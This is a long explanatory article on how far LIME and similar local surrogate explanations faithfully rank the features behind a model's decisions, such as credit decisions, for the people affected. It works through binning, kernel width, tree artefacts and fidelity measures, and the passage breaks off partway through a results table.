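# How far LIME and other local surrogate explanations can be trusted to rank features for the people a model's decisions affect

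## What is a local surrogate explanation, and who is shown its ranking?

A local surrogate explanation explains one prediction by a machine-learning model. A program fits a much simpler model to the original model's outputs for cases similar to the one being explained, then presents the simple model in place of the original. The best-known method, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), dates from 2016 and usually produces a short ranked list of the inputs that weighed most for or against the prediction. A bank, a hospital or an employer can give someone this list as the reasons for a decision.

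A bank might use a model to screen loan applications. The model takes perhaps twenty facts about each applicant, called features, such as income, outstanding debt and number of late payments, and returns a probability that the applicant will default. If the model is a large neural network, or a vote among hundreds of decision trees, nobody can find a reason for the result by following the arithmetic. An explaining program can still treat it as a black-box model, submitting real or invented applications and getting probabilities back without looking inside.

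Building a local surrogate requires access only to the model's inputs and outputs. For one rejected applicant, the program generates thousands of altered applications, known as perturbed samples, and collects the model's probability for each. It then fits a simple formula to the results, giving more weight to samples closer to the real application. The method relies on the model being nearly linear around that application, even if it is highly nonlinear across all applicants. If it is, a weighted sum of a few features will approximate the model there. Each coefficient in that sum serves as an attribution, a score for one feature's part in this one prediction. Sorting the features by the size of their scores gives the feature ranking.

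### The promise of LIME and its objective

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* as a way to explain the predictions of any classifier. They wanted to help people decide whether to trust a prediction before acting on it, or a model before deploying it. In their example, a model predicts flu, and the doctor sees that sneezing and headache counted towards the prediction while the absence of fatigue counted against it. The doctor can then use medical knowledge to accept or reject the prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues wanted explanations that match the model's behaviour near the case and that the audience can understand. They had lay readers in mind, who "may be more comfortable with a small number of weighted features".

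They wrote the general objective as

$$\xi(x) = \underset{g \in G}{\arg\min}\; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

Here *f* is the black-box model, *x* is the case to explain, and *G* is a family of simple models, such as weighted sums or small decision trees. The term π<sub>x</sub> is a weight that shrinks as a perturbed sample departs from *x*. The loss 𝓛 adds up how badly a candidate *g* imitates *f*, counting errors near *x* most heavily, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. In words: among the simple models available, pick the one with the lowest total of local error and complexity. In the version that Ribeiro and colleagues built, *g* is a weighted sum and the loss is a weighted squared error,

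$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{z,\,z'} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2$$

where *z* is a perturbed sample and *z′* a simplified description of it, for instance a row of ones and zeros recording which words of a text remain. Their penalty is zero for a surrogate that uses at most *K* features and infinite for anything longer.

Whoever runs the program picks *K*, so the number of reasons a person receives doesn't show how many features the model used. The loss measures only how closely the surrogate's outputs match the model's. It doesn't measure whether the features are in the right order or whether the coefficients reflect what the model does with them. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged part of this gap, noting that if the model is highly nonlinear even close to *x*, there may be no faithful weighted sum to find. They suggested estimating how well the surrogate fits the perturbed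 samples and showing that estimate to the user.

LIME spread partly because it was convenient. It works on text, images and tables, and its inventors could explain a prediction by a forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop. Its early demonstrations were also vivid. In one, the inventors deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using twenty photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. Ten of 27 graduate students trusted the classifier after seeing only its predictions, but only three did after also seeing which patches of the image LIME highlighted. People still often choose explanation methods for convenience. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 34 researchers and practitioners who had used such methods. Of these, 52.9% said they chose theirs because it was easy to implement or well documented,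 47.1% because it was popular, and 29.4% because it was backed by rigorous research.

### SHAP

The other method people commonly meet is SHAP. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) built it on Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing credit among the members of a team. SHAP starts from the model's average prediction, reveals the applicant's features one at a time, and records how far each one moves the prediction. Because these moves can depend on the order, SHAP averages them over all possible orders. The resulting attributions, added to the average prediction, exactly equal the applicant's prediction. If the average risk of default is 20% and this applicant's is 35%, the attributions might be +12 points for late payments, +6 for debt and −3 for income. Exact computation is slow, so Lundberg and Lee proposed KernelSHAP, which estimates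 the values with a weighted linear fit of the same form as LIME's. KernelSHAP differs mainly in deriving its weights from the Shapley rule, which gives the most weight to samples that keep nearly all or nearly none of the applicant's features. LIME's inventors chose their weights by judgement. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's choices do not recover Shapley values, so its scores need not add up to the prediction.

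### Fidelity, faithfulness, stability and accuracy

People who call an explanation "accurate" or "reliable" may mean any of several properties. Fidelity is how closely the surrogate's outputs match the black-box model's over a stated set of inputs. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation represents the model's behaviour for the case at hand, including which features that behaviour depends on. Stability is how little the explanation changes when someone runs it again or alters the case slightly. The model's own accuracy, which is how often it correctly predicts whether someone will default, is a separate matter.

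A surrogate can have high fidelity and be stable, yet still be unfaithful to the model. Suppose a lender's model uses only income, and an analyst fits a surrogate to its outputs for past applicants who resemble the one being explained. Every one of those applicants pays exactly a third of their income in rent. A surrogate with all its weight on rent therefore has the same fidelity as one with all its weight on income, and the analyst's software, which breaks ties by column order, selects rent. The result is stable, since each run on the same data returns the same list, but it is unfaithful because it ranks first a feature that the model ignores. All of this would be true however accurately the model predicted default.

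Ribeiro and colleagues trained a text classifier to distinguish posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94% of the held-out posts correctly. LIME's list for one post included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. On web pages about the two subjects that the researchers collected separately, accuracy fell to 57.3%. The explanation was useful here because it revealed that the classifier relied on irrelevant words despite its high test score.

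An explanation can also be wrong about a model that is easy to understand. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) applied LIME to a transparent model whose overall feature importances were known exactly. Agreement between LIME's ordering and the true one levelled off at a Kendall's tau of about 0.63, where 1 means identical orderings and 0 means no relation. This means that roughly one pair of features in five was in the wrong order. LIME's ten strongest features and the true ten had a Jaccard overlap of 0.45, or about six features in common. KernelSHAP did better on the same model, reaching a tau of 0.87 with 500 samples. Some of LIME's shortfall may come from comparing many local explanations with one global ordering. Still, the result contrasts with the original LIME paper's test, in which LIME recovered over 90% of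 the words that two transparent text classifiers used. That test measured only whether the right words appeared on the list, not their order.

### Who receives the explanation

Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, divide the audience for explanations into four groups. Developers know the technology and want to debug the model. Operators, such as doctors and bankers, know their field and use the model's outputs to make decisions. Validators, such as auditors, know some of both and check for fairness and compliance. Subjects are the patients and customers whom the decisions affect. They typically know little about the technology or the field, and want to understand or contest a decision. According to *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025), the formal accountability that regulators and auditors look for may conflict with the simplicity that end users want.

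The person affected by a decision has the most trouble judging a ranking, only partly because she lacks expertise. A developer who doubts a ranking can run LIME again, change its settings, try a second method, or alter an input and see how the prediction changes. An auditor can do the same across thousands of cases. A doctor who sees an absurd symptom at the top of the list can disregard the model. A rejected loan applicant gets one list about one decision and cannot query the model, so a faithful ranking and an unfaithful one look the same to her. She can check whether the bank has her income right, but not whether income affected the decision. She is also in a weak position to ask. *Legally-Informed Explainable AI* (2025) describes an imbalance of power in such disputes, especially where the people who run the system have no incentive to take the subject's side.

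Dhar and colleagues hold that explanations of single cases suit people affected by a decision better than explanations of the whole model. However, they assign surrogates such as LIME and SHAP to developers and validators, and give affected people counterfactuals, which state what would have to change to alter the outcome. This is a judgement about design that they ran no experiment to support. Practitioners do not follow this division closely. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 70.6% of respondents had used feature attribution, which includes LIME and SHAP, and 29.4% had intended their explanations for non-experts. Nearly a quarter either had not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it. The sample is small and mostly academic, so these shares are a rough guide at best to what lenders do.

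### How widely people use it

LIME is widely cited. Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?*, found 21,343 papers citing the original by January 2025. An undated entry in a French government software index, code.gouv.fr's *Package Usage*, lists 371,995 downloads of the Python version in a month, although such counts normally include automated installations. The release list in piwheels' *lime* ends in June 2020, so anyone who installs that package gets none of the fixes researchers have proposed since. Hvitfeldt, Pedersen and Benesty (2025) released a more recent version for the R language, *lime*, in December 2025.

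Use of LIME and SHAP varies by field. Among 15 language-technology experts interviewed for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), eight had used SHAP and seven LIME. In health research, SHAP is much more common. *Machine Learning for the Analysis of Healthy Lifestyle Data*, a scoping review, found 22 studies with explanation methods, of which 21 used SHAP and one used LIME. *Machine Learning in Palliative Care*, another review, found one study with LIME, nine with SHAP and 45 with general rankings of feature importance. For British finance, Stephenson Harwood's *The Bank of England and the FCA's survey on AI* reports that 81% of respondents who use AI apply some explanation method, most often feature importance or Shapley values. A borrower who is shown a ranking today is therefore more likely to see one produced with SHAP than with LIME. None of these figures measures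 how many people have been given either kind of ranking as the reasons for a decision.

### What a list of top reasons seems to mean

Suppose the bank's letter gives three reasons: late payments, high debt relative to income, short credit history. Few readers will take this as a description of a formula fitted to invented applications. In interviews about a credit-limit decision, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, found that all nine lay participants could read off from a SHAP chart which features had counted most. Four of them also took the chart as evidence of how the prediction would respond if a feature changed, which it does not show. Ease of reading may make this worse. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, found feature-importance charts among the easiest explanations to understand and among the most prone to over-reading.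 The applicant with the letter in her hand is likely to come away with most of the following beliefs:

- The model used these three features when it assessed her.
- Late payments hurt her more than debt did, and debt more than her short history.
- Nothing missing from the list mattered as much as what is on it.
- The list is a fixed fact about her application. The bank would get the same one tomorrow, and a neighbour with nearly the same file would get it too.
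- With fewer late payments or less debt she would have had a better chance, and late payments are the place to start.
- The bank's model puts late payments first for everyone.
- These are good reasons, in the sense that people with her record really do default more often because of the things on the list.

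## What does a feature's LIME score measure?

If a lender uses LIME to explain a decision, its letter lists late payments above debt when late payments have the larger coefficient, which is the feature's score. In LIME's default version for tabular data, that score is roughly the model's average output for invented applicants who fall in the same range as the real applicant on that feature, minus its average output for invented applicants who fall in any other range. A small change in the real applicant's record could move her prediction by much more than the score, by much less, or in the opposite direction.

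### The default algorithm, step by step

Ribeiro and colleagues first set LIME out for text and images, and the tabular version came with the public software. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, worked out mathematically what that version computes. For numeric features it runs as follows:

1. LIME takes a table of past applicants, usually the model's training data, and cuts each feature at its quartiles. This gives four ranges, called bins, each holding about a quarter of the applicants.
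2. It creates 5,000 perturbed samples. For each one it picks a bin at random for every feature, then draws a value inside that bin from a bell curve cut off at the bin's edges. It treats each feature separately, so a sample with a very high income is as likely as any other to have very high debt.
3. It sends the samples to the black-box model and collects the outputs.
4. It recodes each sample as a row of ones and zeros. A feature gets a 1 if the sample's value lies in the same bin as the real applicant's, and a 0 if it lies anywhere else.
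5. It gives each sample the weight exp(−*m*/2ν²), where *m* is the number of zeros in the row and ν is the kernel width.
6. It fits a weighted sum of the ones and zeros to the model's outputs. The fitting method is ridge regression, a form of least squares that penalises large coefficients, but beside 5,000 samples the default penalty is too small to matter.
7. It sorts the coefficients by absolute size and shows the largest, up to ten unless the user asks for another number.

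Step 4 discards most of the information in the samples. If the applicant owes 10,000, a sample that owes nothing and one that owes 100,000 may both get a 0 for debt, and the regression can't tell them apart. *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) describes the same problem with coding that records only whether a value matches exactly: if a food has 70 grams of sugar per 100 grams, foods with 0 grams and 100 grams both count as not matching. *bLIMEy* (2019) explains that a coefficient under LIME's range coding describes the effect of leaving the range that the case lies in. LIME's output includes that range, for example "debt between 8,000 and 12,000", but a letter that shortens this to "debt" leaves it out.

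Kernel width determines how quickly the weights in step 5 fall. Garreau and von Luxburg write the default as √(0.75*d*), where *d* is the number of features. LIME's documentation gives 0.75√*d*, which is narrower (3.35 instead of 3.87 for an application with 20 features). A sample that shares no bin with the applicant still gets 41% of the weight of a perfect match under the documented setting and 51% under the other formula, however many features there are. With 20 features, a typical sample shares about five bins with the applicant, and the chance of sharing all 20 is about one in a trillion. The default version is therefore local mainly because it codes a feature as 1 when the sample falls in the same bin as the applicant, and the weighting adds little.

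### A difference between two averages

Garreau and von Luxburg proved that as the number of samples grows, each score settles on a fixed value that depends on the model, the applicant's bins and LIME's settings. When the kernel is wide, that value is

$$\text{score}_j = \frac{p}{p-1}\Bigl(\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(z)\mid z_j \text{ in the case's bin}\bigr]-\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(z)\bigr]\Bigr)$$

where *p* is the number of bins per feature, *z* is a perturbed sample and 𝔼 is an average over the samples. Suppose the invented applicants in her debt range have an average predicted risk of 32%, against 26% for all invented applicants. With four bins the score for debt is 4/3 × 6, or 8 percentage points. The fraction in front has a simple job. The overall 26% already includes the quarter of samples in her own range, and the other three quarters must average 24% to produce it. Multiplying by 4/3 turns "her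 range minus everyone" into "her range minus everyone else", which is 32 − 24 = 8.

The full formula, which covers any kernel width, uses the same subtraction but with weighted averages instead of plain ones. At the default width, the weighting has little effect. For 20 features, it raises the share of samples in the applicant's bin on any one feature from 25% to about 26%.

LIME draws the features independently, so each coefficient reduces to a comparison of samples on that feature alone. In ordinary data, people with high debt also differ in income and age, and a regression has to separate their effects. This isn't necessary with LIME's samples, where debt varies independently of income and age.

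A score is therefore always relative to a population. If the lender gives LIME a different table of past applicants, the quartiles change, and so do the values within them. The applicant's scores can then change even though she and the model stay the same. Sokol and Flach warn that someone could manipulate this kind of explanation by altering the data used to fit it.

Most of the theorem's conditions are mild. The model's outputs must be bounded, as probabilities are, and the case must lie within the range of the training data. All features must be numeric, and LIME must fit all of them at once, without first choosing a few. The guarantee is weak for very narrow kernels, and even at ordinary widths the proof requires vastly more than 5,000 samples. In practice, convergence is much better than the bound guarantees. For linear models with 10 and 20 features, scores averaged over 100 runs of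 5,000 samples each matched the predicted values.

Real credit data also breaks the assumption of equal bins. If 60% of past applicants had no late payments, the first two quartile cuts both fall at zero, and LIME has fewer, very unequal bins. It samples bins in proportion to how often they occur in the training data, as *lime tabular*, a public copy of the source code, shows. LIME treats categories such as type of employment similarly, coding a sample as 1 if its category is the same as hers. The score is still her group's average minus everyone else's, but everyone else may make up 40% of the samples for one feature and 75% for another.

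### A linear model with two features

A model simple enough to check by hand shows what this does to a ranking. Let the model's output be 3*A* + 1.5*B*. Among past applicants both features are spread evenly from 0 to 4, and the applicant has *A* = 2.1 and *B* = 3.7. For a linear model, Garreau and von Luxburg's result simplifies to

score = weight × (mean of the case's bin − average of the other bins' means)

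With four bins, the bin means are 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5. The applicant's *A* lies in the third bin. The other three bins average 1.83, so *A*'s score is 3 × (2.5 − 1.83) = 2.0. Her *B* lies in the top bin. The other three average 1.5, so *B*'s score is 1.5 × (3.5 − 1.5) = 3.0. LIME ranks *B* first, although the model gives *A* twice the weight.

With five bins, the means are 0.4, 1.2, 2.0, 2.8 and 3.6. *A* falls in the middle bin, whose mean equals the average of the other four, so *A* scores exactly zero and drops off the list. *B* stays at 3.0.

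When features are independent, KernelSHAP, the other common method, scores each feature of a linear model as weight × (value − mean). The scores are therefore 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 for *A* and 1.5 × 1.7 = 2.55 for *B*. The table also includes LIME with ten bins, which the package offers as an option, and LIME with no bins.

| Measure | A | B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight in the model | 3 | 1.5 | A |
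| LIME, four bins (default) | 2.0 | 3.0 | B |
| LIME, five bins | 0 | 3.0 | B |
| LIME, ten bins | 0.67 | 3.0 | B |
| LIME, no bins | 3.46 | 1.73 | A |
| KernelSHAP | 0.3 | 2.55 | B |

Ranking *B* first is defensible as a comparison with the population. This applicant is close to average on *A* and far above average on *B*, so her output differs from other people's mainly because of *B*. But the ranking would mislead her if she wanted to lower her output, because one unit less of *A* takes off 3 points and one unit less of *B* takes off only 1.5.

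The sizes of the scores are harder to defend. LIME's default gives *A* two thirds of *B*'s score, while KernelSHAP gives it about an eighth. LIME inflates *A*'s score first by using the bin's mean of 2.5 in place of the applicant's actual value of 2.1, which raises her distance from the average from 0.1 to 0.5. It then compares her bin only with the other bins, which raises the score by another third. As the bins get thinner, both effects shrink and the LIME scores of a linear model approach KernelSHAP's. But the average over her bin also becomes much noisier, because about 1,250 of 5,000 samples fall in it when there are four bins and only 50 when there are 100.

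### What LIME gets right

Garreau and von Luxburg test LIME on models whose workings are already known, reasoning that a method that fails on these should not be trusted on harder ones. LIME passes some of these tests. If a bounded model, linear or not, ignores a feature, that feature's score is zero apart from sampling noise. By contrast, a surrogate fitted to past applicants can give rent a score even when the model uses only income, if the two always move together in the data. LIME avoids this by drawing income and rent independently for each sample, which lets the regression separate their effects, but many of the samples then describe people who could not exist.

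If a model is the sum of two others, its LIME scores are also the sums of theirs. A random forest averages many decision trees, so its scores are the averages of the trees' scores, and understanding how LIME treats one tree is enough to understand how it treats the forest. For the same reason, a slight change to a model's outputs changes the scores only slightly.

For linear models, each score is also guaranteed to be proportional to the feature's weight in the model, so doubling a weight doubles the score. But LIME does not rank features by weight, because the constant of proportionality differs from feature to feature. In the example, it was 0.67 for *A* and 2 for *B* with four bins, and 0 for *A* and 2 for *B* with five. The constant depends on which bin the applicant is in and how the bins are spaced, and these alone can reverse the ranking.

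### What the bins do to a ranking

Two applicants who fall in the same bin on every feature get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, because LIME uses only the bin numbers, not the exact values, when it draws and codes its samples. In the two-feature model, someone with *A* = 2.01 and someone with *A* = 2.99 both get a LIME score of 2.0 for *A*. KernelSHAP would give them 0.03 and 2.97. If both have *B* = 3.7, KernelSHAP ranks *B* first for the first person and *A* first for the second, while LIME ranks *B* first for both. The model's outputs for these two people differ by nearly 3 points, but their surrogates are identical, so LIME's scores cannot add up to the correct prediction for both.

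At the edge of a bin, by contrast, a small change in a feature can reverse its score. If *A* rises from 1.99 to 2.01, the applicant crosses from the second bin to the third, and her score for *A* jumps from −2.0 to +2.0, although the model's output rises by only 0.06. In a credit model where a higher output meant higher risk, LIME would list *A* as a point in favour of one applicant and against another who is almost identical. Garreau and von Luxburg suggest that such jumps could explain some of the instability other researchers had seen in LIME when they compared very similar cases.

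The same coding explains why *A* scored zero with five bins. When a value falls in the middle bin, LIME groups the lower and higher values together, and in a linear model their effects cancel. Garreau and von Luxburg demonstrated this with a linear model of ten features, evenly spread training data and a case at the centre. Changing from four bins to five brought all ten scores close to zero. The default of four has no middle bin, which avoids the worst of this for evenly spread data. On skewed data, such as incomes, the mean of one inner bin can still be close to the average of the other three, and the feature then scores near zero however heavily the model weights it.

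### What the kernel width does

Changing the kernel width does not affect the large-sample scores of a linear model, or of any model that adds up a separate contribution from each feature. The width only alters how often the other features lie in the applicant's bins. In these models, the other features contribute the same amount whatever the value of the feature being scored, so their contributions cancel in the subtraction.

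When features interact, a feature's score can depend on the kernel width. Imagine a lender's model with two features, debt and income. For most people, being in the top quarter for debt raises the predicted risk by 5 points. For people in the top quarter for income, it lowers the risk by 10 points, perhaps because banks lend large sums to high earners only after careful checks. The applicant is in the top quarter for both. With a very wide kernel, three quarters of the samples have incomes outside her range, so her debt counts against her, with a score of 0.75 × 5 − 0.25 × 10 = +1.25 points. With a kernel width of 0.5, about 71% of the weight goes to samples in her income range, and the score becomes −5.7. The sign changes at a width of about 1.1, close to the documented default for two features.

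The wide-kernel figure is right for the invented applicants as a whole, but the narrow-kernel figure is more accurate for someone with her income. Garreau and von Luxburg found the same reversal in a model trained on wine data, where one feature's score changed sign as they varied the kernel width. They call this worrying because a user who trusts the list would draw opposite conclusions from two settings. They still advise keeping the kernel wide, and consider the default width satisfactory.

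That advice is technically sound because a narrow kernel gives LIME's invented samples almost no weight. With 20 features and a width of 0.75, their weights add up to about 0.04. The ridge penalty, which is negligible at the default width, then dominates the fit and pulls every score towards zero. So a user cannot make tabular LIME properly local just by reducing the width, unless the model has very few features.

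Garreau and von Luxburg's earlier study, *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), showed that kernel width affects the scores from a simplified LIME even for linear models. This version weights samples by the distance between actual values. For the model 10*x*₁ − 10*x*₂, whose features have equal and opposite weights, the scores were about 11.4 and −4.1 at a width of 1, and at 0.53 the explanation omitted the second feature. Their later analysis showed that the default software avoids this fault because it measures distance by counting bins, but the bins cause other faults.

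### Why tree models produce misleading scores

LIME's comparison with distant samples is most misleading for decision trees and forests, which are common in credit scoring. A tree divides applicants into groups and gives everyone in a group the same output. Suppose a tree predicts a 50% risk for people in both the top quarter for debt and the bottom quarter for income, and a 10% risk for everyone else. An applicant in the top quarter for both debt and income has a predicted risk of 10%, and no change in her debt alone would alter it.

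With a wide kernel, LIME gives her debt a score of +10 points, the difference between the average risk of invented applicants inside her debt range (20%) and outside it (10%). The average inside is higher because a quarter of those applicants have bottom-quarter incomes and a risk of 50%. Her income scores −3.3 points. Debt therefore ranks first on her list as a factor against her, although its score comes from other applicants' results.

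Garreau and von Luxburg proved that this happens whenever a box with an unusual output lines up with the case along one feature, however far away it is along the others. They showed it with a tree fitted to a single bump. Two cases far from the bump, where the model was flat, still received high scores on the feature along which they lined up with it. They think these artefacts become less visible as the number of features grows, because alignment becomes rarer. That is reasonable for boxes bounded on many features, but not for a rule that uses only two. For example, adding 18 unused features to the lending example leaves the debt score at 10 points. Garreau and von Luxburg suggest that weights based on more than bin matches might help.

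### Text and images

Text needs no bins, because a word is either present or absent. To make each perturbed sample, LIME picks how many distinct words to remove, then which ones, and deletes every occurrence of each. A word's score compares versions of the text that keep the word with versions that lack it. The weighting is also more local than in tables. By the formula in Mardaoui and Garreau (2021), *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, a version missing half its words gets about half the full weight at the default width, and one missing nine tenths gets about 2%.

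Mardaoui and Garreau analysed linear models that work on TF-IDF values, which are high when a word is frequent in one text and rare in others. For these models, a word's LIME score is approximately 1.36 × its weight × its TF-IDF value. The constant is the same for every word, so the ranking follows weight times value, without the binning effects that disrupt it in tabular data. They derived this formula for a very wide kernel, but it also matched experiments at the default width. For simple decision trees that test whether certain words occur, the words that decide the outcome get the large scores. Kernel width can still reverse a score's sign. In one restaurant review, the word "came" scored negative at a width of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2; the default is 0.25.

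For images, LIME divides the picture into patches of similar pixels and hides some of them. A vision model cannot take a picture with holes in it, so LIME has to fill the hidden patches, and the scores depend on what it fills them with. Sokol and Flach used a photograph that a model classified as an Eskimo dog with 83% probability. When they covered all but one patch with each patch's own average colour, LIME's usual method, the probability was still 77%. With black patches it fell to 9%. A patch's score under the first method is a poor measure of what that part of the picture contributed, because most of the dog was still recognisable. Some properties cannot be represented as patches at all. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", which no list of patches can explain.

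### Turning the bins off

Turning off the discretize_continuous setting removes the bins from the tabular version. LIME then fits its weighted sum to the features' actual values, after dividing each feature by its standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. Each score becomes a slope that gives the change in the surrogate's output when the feature rises by one standard deviation. *LIMEtree* (2020) describes this as changing the explanation's meaning from the effect of a range to the importance of the raw feature, and calls the procedure fragile.

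In the two-feature model, the standard deviation is 1.15 for both features, so the scores are 3.46 for *A* and 1.73 for *B*. *A* now ranks first for every applicant, including one whose *A* is zero. For a linear model, the ranking therefore depends only on the model and the spread of the training data, not on the applicant. Packages also differ in how they bin features. Garreau and von Luxburg note that the R package iml has no binning step and that another, localModel, makes new bins for each case. Two lenders who both say they use LIME may therefore be reporting different quantities.

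Removing the bins also removes the jumps, and coarse values in a single feature don't necessarily change a ranking much. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, trained a random forest to predict high income from 12 features and explained 120 cases with LIME's bins off. Patel then rounded age to the middle of one of three, five or ten ranges before the model received it. The rankings hardly changed, and the typical set of top three features stayed the same. However, this test coarsened only one feature, in the data going into the model, while LIME's default software coarsens every numeric feature within the explanation itself.

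Slopes computed this way also do not describe the applicant's own neighbourhood. The source code in *lime tabular* centres the samples on the average of the training data unless the user switches on the option sample_around_instance. The weights are supposed to correct for this, but at the default width they correct very little. *Explaining the Explainer* gives a formula that, with 20 features, puts the centre of the weighted samples only 8% of the way from the average applicant to the one being explained. If her debt is two standard deviations above average, her explanation is built around people whose debt is 0.16 standard deviations above average. The option does centre the samples on her, though they still spread by nearly a full standard deviation on each feature, and it has no effect while the bins are on.

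## Does the surrogate match the model near the person being explained?

LIME's software returns a fit score with each explanation, which a lender can use to check quickly whether the surrogate matches the model. The score can be high even when the surrogate matches the model poorly for the applicant, because it is an average over all the perturbed samples, and at the default settings most of those describe people quite unlike her.

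### Two measures of local fidelity

The score is a weighted R²:

$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\sum_i w_i\,\bigl(f(z_i)-g(z_i)\bigr)^2}{\sum_i w_i\,\bigl(f(z_i)-\bar f\,\bigr)^2}$$

Here *f* is the black-box model, *g* is the surrogate, *w*<sub>i</sub> is the weight of sample *z*<sub>i</sub>, and *f̄* is the weighted average of the model's outputs. The top of the fraction adds up the surrogate's errors, and the bottom adds up the errors from always guessing *f̄*. An R² of 1 means the surrogate matches the model perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than that constant guess.

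Because R² is a ratio, it doesn't show how large the surrogate's errors are. If the model's outputs have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points across the samples, a surrogate with an R² of 0.9 is still typically off by about 9.5 points. If the standard deviation is 1 point, a surrogate with an R² of zero is typically off by only 1 point.

Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, uses squared disagreement instead:

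$$D_\mu(g,f)=\mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}\Bigl[\bigl(g(X)-f(X)\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

The square root of the surrogate's mean squared error is a typical error in the model's own units, so for a predicted probability, a value of 0.04 means about 20 percentage points. The error is averaged over a population of inputs, μ, which someone has to choose. It could be real applicants with similar files, or invented ones spread across the whole range of the data. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes locality as a modelling assumption about which altered cases should represent nearby alternatives.

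Some users of LIME don't check whether the surrogate matches the model near the case being explained. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework* (2026), a study of energy systems, takes a high R² to mean that LIME's coefficients represent the model's local behaviour well. That follows only if the samples were close to the case and no very different coefficients would have fitted them equally well. Burger's experiments give reason to doubt both conditions.

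### How an average hides errors near the case

If the inputs fall into several regions, the overall squared disagreement between the surrogate and the model is the average of each region's squared disagreement, weighted by the region's share of the inputs. A region with 4% of the inputs gets 4% of the weight, even if it contains the person who asked for the explanation.

Burger measured the effect on an artificial problem with two features. A small neural network learned to separate two interlocking crescents of points, and Burger picked 50 locations where its output was within one percentage point of 50%. Around each location, he drew 3,000 random samples and fitted a logistic surrogate, which converts a weighted sum into a probability. He tested the surrogate on another 4,500 samples.

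| Distance from the case | Share of samples | Squared disagreement | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.1094 | 33 points |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.0838 | 29 points |
| 0.7 or more | 78.3% | 0.0437 | 21 points |
| Whole neighbourhood | 100% | 0.0536 | 23 points |

The squared disagreement between the surrogate and the network was twice as large close to the case as it was overall. At the case itself, where the network's output was about 50%, the surrogate was off by 19 percentage points on average. The surrogate reduced squared disagreement by 74% compared with a constant guess over the whole neighbourhood, but by only 26% close to the case. Fitting the surrogate to the network's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no decisions made almost no difference.

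These figures are not estimates of LIME's error on credit data, because Burger chose cases on the boundary between the two classes, where a classifier's output tends to change fastest, and the surrogate weighted every sample equally, while LIME gives nearer samples somewhat more weight. But borderline applicants have the most reason to ask what tipped the decision, and the dilution gets much worse as features are added. With the same kind of random noise, the share of samples within 0.3 of the case falls from 4.3% with two features to about one in 8,000 with five.

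### Samples that describe nobody

LIME draws each feature separately, so its samples can include a 22-year-old with a 30-year credit history. The lender's model was trained only on real applicants, so its output for this invented one depends on how it happens to extrapolate. LIME fits the surrogate to that output along with the outputs for the other samples.

*Gaussian perturbation interpretability for regression techniques to understand retrieval black-boxes* (2026) gives an example from atmospheric science. A very strong signal at a wavelength of 4.3 micrometres occurs only when carbon dioxide dominates the atmosphere, and the signals at 4.2 and 4.4 micrometres are then high too. Raising the 4.3 signal alone produces a spectrum that no atmosphere could have, and models give erratic outputs for such inputs.

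How often LIME's samples land in regions with little real data depends on how strongly the features are correlated. Burger compared two ways of adding random noise to a case, one that treated the features as independent and one that preserved their correlation. For two almost perfectly correlated breast-cancer measurements, radius and perimeter, independent noise put 66% of samples in such regions, compared with 12% for correlated noise. For radius and texture, which are only weakly correlated, both figures were about 7%.

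A generator that preserves correlations can still produce impossible values. Burger also added noise to records from the Adult census dataset, in which many people have neither capital gains nor capital losses. Noise added to a zero makes it negative half the time, so about three quarters of the samples for such a person have a negative gain or loss, which is impossible. Overall, 72.9% of samples with independent noise and 73.2% with correlated noise broke a physical constraint, while samples drawn from real people nearby never did. The rate depends heavily on the features, though. LIME's own sampler broke a constraint in only 0.2% of samples when it was run on six census features that did not include capital gains or losses.

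Like the kernel width, unrealistic combinations do not affect the scores when a model simply adds up a separate contribution from each feature, but they matter when features interact. Suppose a forest lowers the predicted risk for a long credit history only in people over 25, and none of the lender's past applicants under 25 had a long history. A 40-year-old's score for credit history will then partly reflect the forest's predictions for young people with long histories, which were never tested against real outcomes. *Regional Explanations* (2026) lists LIME's failure to account for dependence between features among the reasons its explanations are inconsistent. It also reports that LIME has difficulty finding the locally important features when a model follows different rules in different regions.

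Unrealistic samples can be useful, for example when an engineer wants to know how a model handles strange inputs. Burger advises matching the samples to the purpose of the explanation. A model's owner can also deliberately make explanations of this kind hide a feature the model relies on.

### LIME's samples against real neighbours

Burger also tested whether the choice of samples changes the ranking. The model was a random forest trained on six features from the census data: age, working hours, type of employer, marital status, occupation and family relationship. Burger explained the predictions for 250 people several times each, changing only the samples. Every version used LIME's weighted regression with the bins off. The reference explanation used the 150 real people most similar to the case as samples. Other versions redrew samples from those 150, or shuffled each feature's values among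 the samples, which kept the values but broke the correlations between features. The last version used LIME's own sampler. Burger then compared every surrogate with the forest on the 50 most similar people from a separate part of the data.

| Samples | Top feature differs from reference | Squared disagreement | Error for the person explained | Samples flagged as anomalous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
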